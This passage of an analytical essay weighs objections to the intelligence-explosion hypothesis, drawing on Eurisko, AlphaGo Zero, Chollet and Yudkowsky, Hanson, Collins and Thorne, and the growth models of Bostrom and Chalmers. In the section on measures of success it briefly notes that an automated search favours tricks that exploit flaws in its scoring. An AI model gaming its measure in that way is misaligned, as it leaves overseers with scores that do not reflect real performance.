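The obvious remedy was to let a program explore heuristics the way AM had explored mathematics. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that this was much harder than he had expected, and that the difficulty showed him why AM had worked at all. LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a LISP function often yields another meaningful mathematical idea. It has no such relationship to heuristics, so when he made similar changes to the code of a good heuristic, the new rule was almost always useless or worse.

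Lenat therefore designed a new language for his next program, Eurisko. In this language, each heuristic consisted of dozens of separate entries for its conditions, actions and other properties, rather than a single block of code. Changing one entry usually produced a heuristic that still made sense.

Eurisko picked a topic, then a task within it, then the heuristics that seemed relevant. It ran them, reviewed the outcome and started again. Its concepts had ratings from 0 to 1,000, which changed with experience.

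Eurisko's most striking success came in a wargame in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat's team entered 146 game concepts by hand, and Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles. In these battles, for example, a ship with enough armour proved invulnerable to energy guns, so Eurisko lowered its rating of energy guns from 500 to 100. Its fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. New tournament rules then nullified most of the fleet's unusual features, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

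Eurisko did much worse when it worked on itself. Lenat had stored its control procedure as data it could alter, so that it could improve how it worked. The alterations always caused bugs, which he put down to an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Eurisko's most general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, rarely produced anything useful either. It succeeded mostly where a person had supplied detailed knowledge of the subject and a suitable language for it.

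This history fits the objection quite well. When AM stalled, Lenat worked out why and designed something better, which neither program could do for itself. But two programs from the 1970s and 1980s are a small sample, and the explanation of their limits is largely Lenat's own. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

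### Doing a task and getting better at it

Programs that learn far better than Eurisko may still have the same weakness. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted that AI would surpass people within thirty or forty years, but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks that people who expect one confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence.

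Walsh's main example is deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning had dramatically improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. People had improved deep learning themselves, with difficulty. Walsh sees the same pattern in people, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Measured intelligence has risen over the past century, but only slowly.

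In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that a superintelligent system would by definition surpass people in every field, including AI research, so if anyone could make a more intelligent successor, it could. He admitted that whether such improvement is possible remains speculative, and for that reason called Walsh's objection probably the strongest of those he considered.

Like Good's argument, the reply starts with a machine that is already better than people at everything, whereas Walsh questions how machines would get that far. His distinction has a limit too, because it works best for systems with tasks like recognising speech. If a system's task is AI research, getting better at its task means getting better at improving AI.

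Even then, its discoveries might only let the laboratory run more copies of it, without making any of them a better researcher.

Access to its own code would not be enough for an AI to understand itself, either. Yampolskiy points out that people have their own source code, DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. But software is much easier to experiment on than a genome. Developers can edit a program, test the new version and copy it if it works, even if they do not fully understand why it does.

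### Minds that nobody understood

Natural selection produced the human mind without understanding anything. It works because some variants leave more descendants than others. Improving a mind therefore does not always require understanding it.

Hall also used evolution to question whether search must eventually stop making progress. The number of possible variations grows as organisms become more complex, so if evolution were like AM, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it did not, something must keep the search manageable, and Hall thought programmers could probably adapt the technique for software if they found it.

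Lenat's work suggests one candidate, a way of representing designs in which small changes usually make sense. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had noticed in 1969 how remarkable it was that genes have this property. Evolution shows that search can replace understanding, but it took billions of years and an immense number of organisms, so it doesn't show that search can do this quickly.

Training a neural network is a much faster kind of search. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and a measure of error. The network's internal settings, which may number in the billions, start at random values. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each setting would affect the error, shifts all the settings slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this a vast number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and its makers can explain only parts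 of how it works.

A defender of the objection can reply that developers had to understand the training process, at least partly, to improve it. That is true, but it is a much weaker requirement than understanding the mind that training produces. The code that trains a network is far shorter and simpler than the resulting network. To improve its successor, an AI system might only have to understand that code, which people wrote and can read, and not its own intelligence.

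AlphaGo Zero showed how much a machine can learn without human examples. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned the board game Go partly from the games of human experts, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules but no human games. It began with random moves and learned by playing against itself.

In each position, AlphaGo Zero looked ahead through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. This search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen on its own. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate those moves and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better moves to learn from. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

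Landgrebe and Smith maintain that the 2016 program's method suits only a narrow set of problems, such as games with completely fixed rules. They also stress that engineers had supplied it with carefully packaged examples of play. AlphaGo Zero learned without such examples but still depended on fixed rules. It also supports Walsh's distinction, because it became much better at Go without changing the learning method that people had designed.

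### Search needs a measure of success

Go is also convenient because a simple count at the end of a game shows who won, without error and with almost no computation. The other successful searches had some way of telling better from worse too. Organisms left more or fewer descendants, neural networks made larger or smaller errors, and Eurisko's fleets won or lost simulated battles.

A search can succeed without understanding if it has a reliable measure of success. Critics can make the stronger objection that open-ended research often has no such measure.

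Some parts of AI research have quick tests of success. A developer can time a piece of code to see whether it runs faster, or check whether a new training method reaches the same error with less compute. Chan and colleagues noted that such tests are a reason to expect that AI systems could learn to do AI research from their own attempts. But there is no simple test for which problem deserves a year's work, or for whether a new system is more intelligent or merely better at the tests.

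Testing also takes more work as the search moves from products to methods, and recursive self-improvement depends on better methods. Lenat found that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because Eurisko might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge the heuristic. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. They can test a finished network by running it, but to test a new training method they have to train a network, and perhaps several. To test a better way of inventing training methods, they would have to repeat that process many times.

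A poor measure can also mislead the search, which will favour anything that raises the score, including tricks that exploit flaws in the scoring. Even a good measure does not explain why a design scores well or badly. After energy guns did badly in the simulations, Eurisko formed the rule that a weapon that cannot hit at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought the rule was a good one, but the guns had failed mainly because of armour, so Eurisko had reached a sound rule for the wrong reason. This hardly mattered in the game, because more simulated battles could test the next design. Researchers without such a test must rely on their reasons being right, which requires understanding.

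Human scientists often work without a reliable measure of whether an idea is good. They use their judgement, argue with colleagues and sometimes learn only years later whether they were right. Machines may also be able to do research without such a measure, but they would need good judgement. Developers could try to train that judgement on the record of past research or on experts' ratings. It would then be only as reliable as the record or the experts, and might be worst at recognising new kinds of discovery. One AI system could also judge another's work, but the two might share blind spots.

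How much this slows the loop depends on how much of the work can be usefully measured. Any judgements that only people can make would limit the pace, however fast machines did the rest.

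## The objection that intelligence depends on society

When scientists cannot measure whether an idea is good, they argue about it with colleagues. They also rely on instruments, textbooks and laboratories that other people made. Some critics conclude that intelligence belongs to societies at least as much as to individual minds. If so, an AI system working on its successor would be like a scientist cut off from everyone else, and would make little progress however intelligent it was.

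### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made this case in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published his passage-by-passage answer, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues as follows:

1. Intelligence fits a particular situation. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, so no intelligence is general.
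2. A human brain develops human intelligence only within a human culture.
3. No individual could build a superhuman AI. Only civilization as a whole could, over a very long time.
4. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in things like books, mathematics, computers and the institutions of science.
5. Civilization is therefore what improves itself, and it does so at a roughly linear pace.

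Chollet concludes that a superhuman AI, like an individual human, could not build something greater than itself. It would be one more contributor to civilization, and progress would continue much as before.

This argument disputes claim 2, that AI can do AI research without people. It also disputes claim 3, because if each gain brought a proportionate further gain, progress would not stay linear.

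### No free lunch

Chollet supports his first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Suppose a coin has landed heads twice and someone has to guess the third flip. If every sequence of three flips is equally likely, then heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails turn up equally often, so any guess is right half the time. On the same assumption, even a thousand heads in a row would not help predict the next flip.

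The theorem is correct, but it gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including all those in which the past is no guide to the future. Yudkowsky replies that we don't live in one of those. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip lands heads is:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

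After a thousand heads and no tails, the rule gives 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. After 73 heads and 27 tails, it gives 74/102, or about 73%. The rule starts with no information about either coin, but it soon predicts almost as well as if it had the right figure built in. If the coin is fair, the rule settles near 50% and loses very little.

Laplace's rule is therefore more general than a predictor that always predicts 73%, which would do badly with most other coins. A person is more general still, because if heads and tails alternate, a person spots the pattern and becomes nearly certain of the next flip, while Laplace's rule stays at about 50%. Solomonoff's method of prediction, if anyone could run it, would be more general than a person. Some minds can cope with a much wider range of regular environments than others, even though none can cope with every conceivable environment.

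Chollet's premise is partly right, since any mind needs assumptions that suit its surroundings. But the range of surroundings can be very broad. People, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, although nothing in human evolution prepared them for it.

Chollet also imagines a newborn human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, and doubts it would survive more than a few days. The example suggests a mind needs some experience of a new situation, but doesn't show how much. Yudkowsky asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use the body.

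### Children, geniuses and civilization

Chollet's evidence for the second premise, which he admits is scarce, is that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language when they return to society. Yudkowsky compares this to eyesight, where the brain's visual system develops badly without visual input in childhood, even though genes determine much of its structure. Human ancestors nearly always grew up with light and with other people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without them. The cases of wild children therefore do not show how much of intelligence comes from culture, or whether engineers could supply it in another way.

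Language models learn from an enormous written record of human culture without growing up in a society, so a child raised in the wild is a poor comparison. Culture also depends on brains. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist thinks research on human uniqueness suggests that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements in the brain. If he is right, fairly small changes in individual minds can transform what a society can do.

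Chollet also argues that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable, and in practice they don't. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who responded by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky also gives a biological reason why people differ so little. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour such a rare combination, so all healthy people share the same complex mental machinery. Machines could differ from us far more than Einstein differed from his neighbours. This weakens Chollet's evidence against very capable machines, but it is not evidence that anyone can build them.

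The third premise seems to rest on a general rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilization has. Yudkowsky points out that the chess computer Deep Blue was already a counterexample, as was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go in three days. A single person can also outperform a large group. In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion beat thousands of players who worked together in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky thinks that people combine their abilities inefficiently because speech conveys so little information.

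These examples disprove the general rule, but AI research could still depend on society. Once a chess game begins, a player needs nothing from outside it, although Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players. A project to build a better AI needs chips, electricity, data and time for experiments throughout, and other people currently provide much of that.

### How much faster minds would help

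Chollet even says that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still use ordinary computers. Even if they had to run smaller experiments, he would expect them to make progress much faster, perhaps by a factor of 50.

Progress can become 50 times faster only if the parts of research that do not speed up with the researchers, such as waiting for experiments to finish, take up no more than about 2% of research time now. If they take up 20%, progress can never become more than five times faster. That would still be a large gain, so Chollet's statement is too strong. But Yudkowsky's figure depends on a proportion that he did not measure, and on how far the researchers could reduce it by choosing quicker experiments.

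Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, defend a claim close to Chollet's fourth premise. They distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg infer that machines would probably overtake human techne gradually, presumably because machines would have to pass through a wider range of human ability.

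History shows how much people can achieve without becoming more intelligent. But because intelligence stayed almost constant throughout, we cannot infer from history how fast techne would improve if intelligence also rose.

### Whether civilization improves at a steady pace

Chollet's evidence for linear progress comes mainly from science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and he sees a similar pattern in mathematics and medicine. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but he blames human bureaucracies and would not expect a unified agent to have the same problem. He also replies that world economic output has clearly grown exponentially over longer periods.

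The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on his blog *Windows on Theory*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, including the point that the individuals who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone. But he disagrees about the pace of science, which he thinks has been accelerating because each advance helps to produce others. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He grants that a large, fast simulation of even average people would speed up discovery, but expects the acceleration to come from better tools instead.

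Chollet and his critics are partly measuring different things. World output can grow exponentially while major discoveries arrive at a constant rate, especially if each discovery takes more researchers than the last. Barak's position also shows that the fifth premise contains two separate claims, because someone can believe that it is civilization as a whole that improves itself and still expect the improvement to accelerate.

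### Innovation spread across an economy

Hanson objects mainly to what he calls a local intelligence explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the typical scenario, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, make a big innovation in the system's design and quickly pull ahead.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008. Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools and to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asks what could persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

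The closest real case he knows of is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create tools that would help people make better tools. His team built a working system and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing and had a skilled team devoted to self-improvement, yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

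Hanson argues that most tools become effective only through thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of people who build and use them, and he does not think Engelbart lacked some crucial idea. He expects intelligence to be similar to these tools, with most of its value in many fairly specific abilities and no simple essence for one team to discover.

But people still did the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools. A better text editor makes a programmer somewhat faster, whereas an AI system that programs can do some of the programmer's work. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not partly because of how quickly an agent's output becomes an input to its next improvement.

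The need for many insights may not be an obstacle either. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could support millions of automated researchers, and a workforce of that size could look for many small improvements. But it would still need some substitute for the users who discover what is wrong with a tool.

Hanson's view is more convincing as a prediction about who would benefit. He lists information leaks and shared standards among the reasons competitors stay close together, and thinks they helped make the transitions to farming and industry less winner-takes-all than earlier ones. These factors might spread an intelligence explosion across many companies without preventing it.

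The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that the loop is not new. People have always used their latest tools to make the next ones, and computers already do calculations for designers that no person could do. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses its faster chips to design the next ones, yet its growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's.

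A company's growth is a poor measure of its technology, though, since demand can level off while the products keep improving. Intel's feedback loop also depended on people, so the example does not show what would happen without them. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of precedent more generally, on the grounds that a nuclear bomb and an investment portfolio both involve positive feedback, but the bomb's cycles are far faster.

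Vinding's second argument is harder to dismiss. He expects that even with a million times as many agents writing software, other bottlenecks would appear, such as energy and hardware production. Removing them would require advancing the whole economy. How soon these bottlenecks matter depends on how far software can improve on existing chips, a question Eth and Davidson tried to answer with their estimates of r.

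### Learning from a community

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2024) gives a more detailed account of what machines lack. He compares people to thermometers, because their language and most of their knowledge depend on the society around them, as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it. He thinks the brain's main function is to extract knowledge from the groups a person belongs to.

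People learn from others in stages. Small children learn to speak, and to tell truth from falsehood, from a few people they trust. At school they learn to write and begin technical subjects, and as adults they may join specialist groups such as research teams. Language models skip the first stage and much of the second. They start with the internet, where cranks and experts can look alike, and developers try to correct the results afterwards.

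In research, the models chiefly lack tacit knowledge, which experts pick up by talking and working together and have not written down. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe scientists who tried to build an early type of carbon dioxide laser from circuit diagrams. They naturally placed its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. A group with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. The wire's length turned out to be critical, but scientists could copy the arrangement successfully without knowing that.

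Experts also use tacit knowledge to decide what to ignore. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a familiar kind of attack on relativity. A language model might reach the same verdict from the statistics of published text, but Collins and Thorne object that those statistics would also count against every truly new idea.

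Scientists eventually write much of this knowledge down. But frontier research keeps producing more that is not yet written, so on this view a machine that learns from text will always be behind.

AI research may be an easier case than gravitational-wave physics. Its experiments run on computers, which record the code, settings and results. A company could also give its AI systems the messages its researchers send each other, which Collins and Thorne count as a continuation of conversation among people who already know each other. They also accept that machines could contribute to "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that they advance by solving set puzzles. Making training code run faster is that kind of puzzle, but choosing a new research direction is not.

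They are less convincing about how language models improve. They argue that models can suddenly succeed at a problem because people have written more about it or corrected the models by hand, even if the models reason no better than before. This probably explains some cases, but it cannot explain the gains that models make by learning from their own successful attempts.

Collins and Thorne allow that a machine could one day join a group of experts and learn from what they say, but it would need a structured education first. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and believes he still lacks something they got from their general training in physics. Collins and Thorne also predict that language models will not exceed human understanding, but their evidence is about present training methods and supports only a much weaker claim.

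### A community of machines

Hall agreed that communities can do what individuals cannot, but drew the opposite conclusion. A single scientist has limited memory, grows old and dies, but none of this limits science as a whole. Prevailing theories may blind scientists until somebody overturns them. Hall argued that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that emulates the scientific community.

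*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also takes a society of interacting agents in a virtual world as the default scenario, and suggests that competition for computing resources would favour ever more intelligent agents. Such a society would go through a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) predicts an intelligence explosion but says the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself is almost certainly wrong. It attributes earlier leaps in intelligence to social changes such as larger primate groups, language, and, later, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system achieved.

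Evans and colleagues find a small version of this inside current AI. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, produce something like a debate between perspectives. When the researchers deliberately strengthened this pattern, they found that it helped explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewards only correct answers also makes such debates more common. The researchers expect people to remain part of the larger society of AI agents, but their evidence about reasoning models does not show that people are necessary to it.

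Hall's argument is incomplete, because a community needs variety as well as numbers. He stressed that science often depends on mavericks such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. He also argued that individuals often have the wrong biases, but a community can try out many different ones. A million copies of one model would all have the same training and might all miss the same idea. Developers could train several different models or give the copies different experience, but nobody knows how much variety would be enough.

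Hall also conceded that the need for a community would slow progress. He thought the community would have to consist of machines as intelligent as research scientists, roughly the top 1% of people, rather than the average person. The machines would then need time to develop theories and more time to put them into practice. If Chan and colleagues are right, the compute to run many such machines may now exist, but the other delays remain.

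A community of machines would also have limited contact with the physical world. This matters less for AI research than for most sciences, but machines that studied only AI would still depend on people for new chips and power stations until robots could build them.

Data are a related problem. Even if machines can generate their own training data in mathematics, they cannot learn what customers want or what happened yesterday just by exchanging outputs.

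Human science also has institutions that test its results, including rival laboratories, journals and users who abandon products that don't work. *Autoreflection* (2026) gives an early example of how hard it is to reproduce these institutions among AI agents. On clawXiv, a site for papers by AI agents, the most upvoted paper was a theory of "agentic minds". The accounts that discussed it might have belonged to its author, copies working for its author or people pretending to be AI agents. Votes from such a group are weak evidence of whether a theory is true. Evans and colleagues recommend putting as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, with defined roles like those of a judge and jury.

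### Needing a society to begin or to continue

AI could not have begun without human society. People invented the computers and the training methods, and wrote most of the text from which language models learn. Chollet's points about children raised in the wild and about the long collective effort behind AI support this. But AI's dependence on society for its origin is compatible with bootstrapping. A child needs other people to learn a language, but can still use it after those people have died. Good's argument also started with a machine that people had built.

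The objection works only if AI development must keep drawing on human society. Its defenders therefore have to identify something that each new round of development requires and that machines cannot provide. A need for constant discussion and criticism would not be enough if other machines could meet it.

Vinding's chips and electricity meet this requirement as long as people have to produce them, although software could keep improving for a time on the existing supply. The tacit knowledge that Collins and Thorne describe meets it as long as people do the research at the frontier. If machines came to do most of that research, new tacit knowledge would start to come from their own work, and human scientists might be the ones trying to catch up from the written reports.

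## The objection that exponential growth is assumed, not shown

Critics of the growth premise ask why each gain in capability should bring at least a proportionate further gain. Their objection applies even if AI can work without people, because machines could do all the research at the frontier and still improve more slowly every year. The critics suspect that supporters assume rapid growth at the start and then present it as a conclusion.

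### Circular, unsupported or extrapolated

The objection that exponential growth is assumed can mean three different things. It can mean that the argument is circular, or begs the question, because it uses a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has independent reason to accept. An example is the claim that AI will improve ever faster because self-improving systems do that. It can also mean that there is real evidence for the growth premise but far too little of it, as when someone forecasts a runner's marathon time from the first hundred metres. Or it can mean that the argument extends a past trend without giving any reason for it to continue, like assuming that a puppy that doubled its weight in ten days will keep doubling it every ten days.

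Circularity is the most serious charge and the easiest to make wrongly. The premises of any valid argument already contain its conclusion. If dA/dt = kA², then A becomes infinite at a finite date, so using that equation in one sense assumes an explosion, just as using an exponent of 0.5 instead of 2 assumes that progress will fall behind an exponential. The charge depends on whether the exponent is accepted for some reason, such as a measurement, other than the result it gives. If the measurement is bad, the premise lacks support, but the argument is not circular.

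### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. As *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains, he argues that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but that its successors build on it and have steeper curves. Integrated circuits, for example, replaced separate transistors, which had replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil holds that these successive S-curves add up to steady exponential growth, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. He traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life and brains, to human technology, and expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

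A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new technology arrives soon enough after the last. Suppose each one raises the limit on capability tenfold. If one arrives every ten years, capability rises tenfold per decade. If the gaps are ten years, then twenty, then forty, growth is much slower than exponential, even though each technology still brings a tenfold gain. Kurzweil's argument is an extrapolation, because his evidence that the gaps will stay short is that they have been short so far.

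The law is also hard to test. Under the law, every technology will level off, so no single case of levelling off counts against it. Only a long wait for a successor technology would, so anyone who relies on the law has to say in advance how long a wait would refute it. An exponential curve also rises by the same percentage every year, so it does not single out any date. The date in the 2040s has to come from further assumptions, such as how much computing a mind requires.

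In the longer record, from the Big Bang onwards, Kurzweil's milestones come closer together as they approach the present. But the entries in almost any list that people drew up from memory would do the same, because they know far more about recent events. The forecaster Theodore Modis has also fitted an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off, to data of this kind.

Fisher and Severini distinguish strong "transformationalists", who think that AI will inevitably transform society, from weak ones, who think it likely. Kurzweil belongs to the strong camp, and has called the Singularity our "destiny". That version of his view comes close to begging the question, because nobody who doubts the Singularity will happen has a reason to believe that it is destined. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, also in the strong camp, argued in 1983 that people could be surer of the Singularity than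 of the technical process that would bring it about. But we would need to understand that process to know whether the trend can continue.

Bostrom took the weaker position in 2009. He wrote that a "posthuman" future depends on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he thought both conditions likely but not certain. His argument leaves open the points that critics dispute, so it is not circular, but both conditions still need evidence.

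### Hall and the trend of science

Hall also applied an exponential trend to a community of machines that could improve itself without limit. He modeled it on the scientific community, and noted that science and technology have improved themselves exponentially through positive feedback.

Hall's argument is not circular either, because a sceptic can accept the history of science as evidence. But a few centuries of exponential growth are compatible with a distant ceiling. The number of scientists also grew enormously over that period, so the trend does not show what a community of fixed size would achieve. Hall was extrapolating, though fairly modestly. He used the trend to argue that learning has no limit, not that it would be quick, and he expected any takeoff to be slower than other writers imagined.

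He was less modest about computer hardware. In a footnote on Moore's law, he remarked that people had predicted its end so often since the 1970s that the burden of proof "lies completely on any critiquer". Those failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next one, at least if it rests on the same reasoning, but they are not a reason to think that the law will never end.

Hall's thousandfold speed-up in ten years also requires a doubling every year. Under the usual law, with a doubling every two years, the gain over the same period is 32-fold.

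Critics of Moore's law have since given specific reasons to expect it to fail. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more densely makes the circuits hard to keep cool, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He writes that many forecasters expect the law to fail this decade and that most of the others think it already has. Critics who give reasons like these have done what Hall could fairly ask of them.

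### Chalmers and the Turing comparison

Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the ability to design AI keeps pace with intelligence. He considered whether returns might diminish, and replied that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs and so to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he noted that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important, though he thought their design abilities differed by a relatively small amount.

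Thorstad points out that the claim about breakthroughs only restates the thesis. Taken alone it would beg the question, so everything depends on Turing.

Thorstad's first objection is that Turing provides a single observation, while the thesis has to hold over a long series of improvements. A hundred steps of 10% each would multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. A sceptic can accept that returns were high at one moment and still expect them to fall later. Turing also worked at an unusually favourable moment, the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

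Thorstad also objects that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability. The thesis says that more intelligence brings more design ability, but the example of Turing is about a designer's ability and the system he produced. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers. Chalmers lets readers replace intelligence with another quantity, so he could restate the example in terms of design ability alone. A small difference in the designers' ability would then have to produce a large difference in the design ability of what they built. But Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything, and his work is a reason to think he was far better at design than an average person.

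The comparison also gives no usable ratio. If the average person designs nothing of importance, the ratio between a computer and what that person designs is infinite or undefined. So we cannot use the comparison to work out whether a 10% better designer would produce a 10% better system or a 2% better one.

Chalmers replied to his critics in a 2012 special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the singularity. He kept the qualified form of his argument, in which AI leads to superintelligence "absent defeaters", such as disasters or a decision not to build the systems. The qualification is a good answer to the charge that he called the explosion inevitable. It does not answer the objection about diminishing returns, which would make the proportionality thesis false even if nothing stopped the machines from using their abilities. The right objection to the thesis is therefore that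 it lacks support. It could be tested empirically, but the example of one famous designer is weak evidence for it.

### Bostrom's falling recalcitrance

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the single comparison with an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online discussion of the book, sets out as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

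Optimization power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If a system contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get faster, hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by another unit.

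He inferred this from Moore's law. Suppose that systems double in capacity every 18 months while people put in a constant amount of effort. In each period the same effort adds twice as many units as in the one before, so the effort per unit must be halving. Bostrom then let the system add its own effort to the people's. If c is the people's constant effort and I is the system's intelligence, measured so that the system contributes I units of effort, the equation becomes:

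dI/dt = (c + I) × I

While I is small, this is close to exponential growth with a doubling every 18 months. The crossover comes when the system contributes as much as the people do, at I = c. From then on, the time needed to grow m-fold is:

18 × log₂(2m / (m + 1)) months

The equation gives a doubling after 7.5 months, a thousandfold rise after 17.97 months and an infinite value at 18 months. Thorstad's figures are 7.5, 17.9 and 18, which match apart from rounding, though the equation gives only about a 260-fold rise at 17.9 months. However, Thorstad's description of the model leaves out the people's effort. Without that effort, a curve that became infinite after 18 months would take nine months to double, not 7.5.

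The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. Each case in the table starts at the crossover with the same effort and recalcitrance, and the cases differ only in what happens to recalcitrance afterwards.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
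| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

Only the case in the top row leads to infinity, but the first doublings differ by only a few months, so an observer who saw just one doubling could easily mistake one case for another.

Thorstad argues that Bostrom misread Moore's law in two ways. First, research effort rose rather than staying constant. By 2014, each doubling of hardware capacity took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Second, intelligence did not keep pace with hardware. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

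The point about effort is a weaker objection than Thorstad suggests. He takes it to show that recalcitrance was rising, but the eighteenfold increase is in the effort per doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit. With a doubling every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If transistors were the right measure of capability, and machines supplied research effort in proportion to it, growth would still be hyperbolic, with an exponent of about 1.8 instead of 2.

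Thorstad's point about intelligence defeats the inference. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then a unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. In that case, recalcitrance was rising, and growth in Bostrom's model would be slower than exponential. The same history can support either result, depending on how someone converts hardware into intelligence, and Moore's law does not determine that conversion. Bostrom's argument is not circular, because he offered historical evidence, but the evidence does not establish the premise.

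He gave five other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers who had copied a human brain in software could simplify the copy or run copies of different people. They could train a system on more data, such as the whole Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. A single insight might be all that was missing. Or a system might suddenly become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself that way. Thorstad thinks that copied brains, more data and more hardware could well bring improvements, but sees no reason why the improvements would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. The other two reasons, in his view, merely restate the hope of an explosion.

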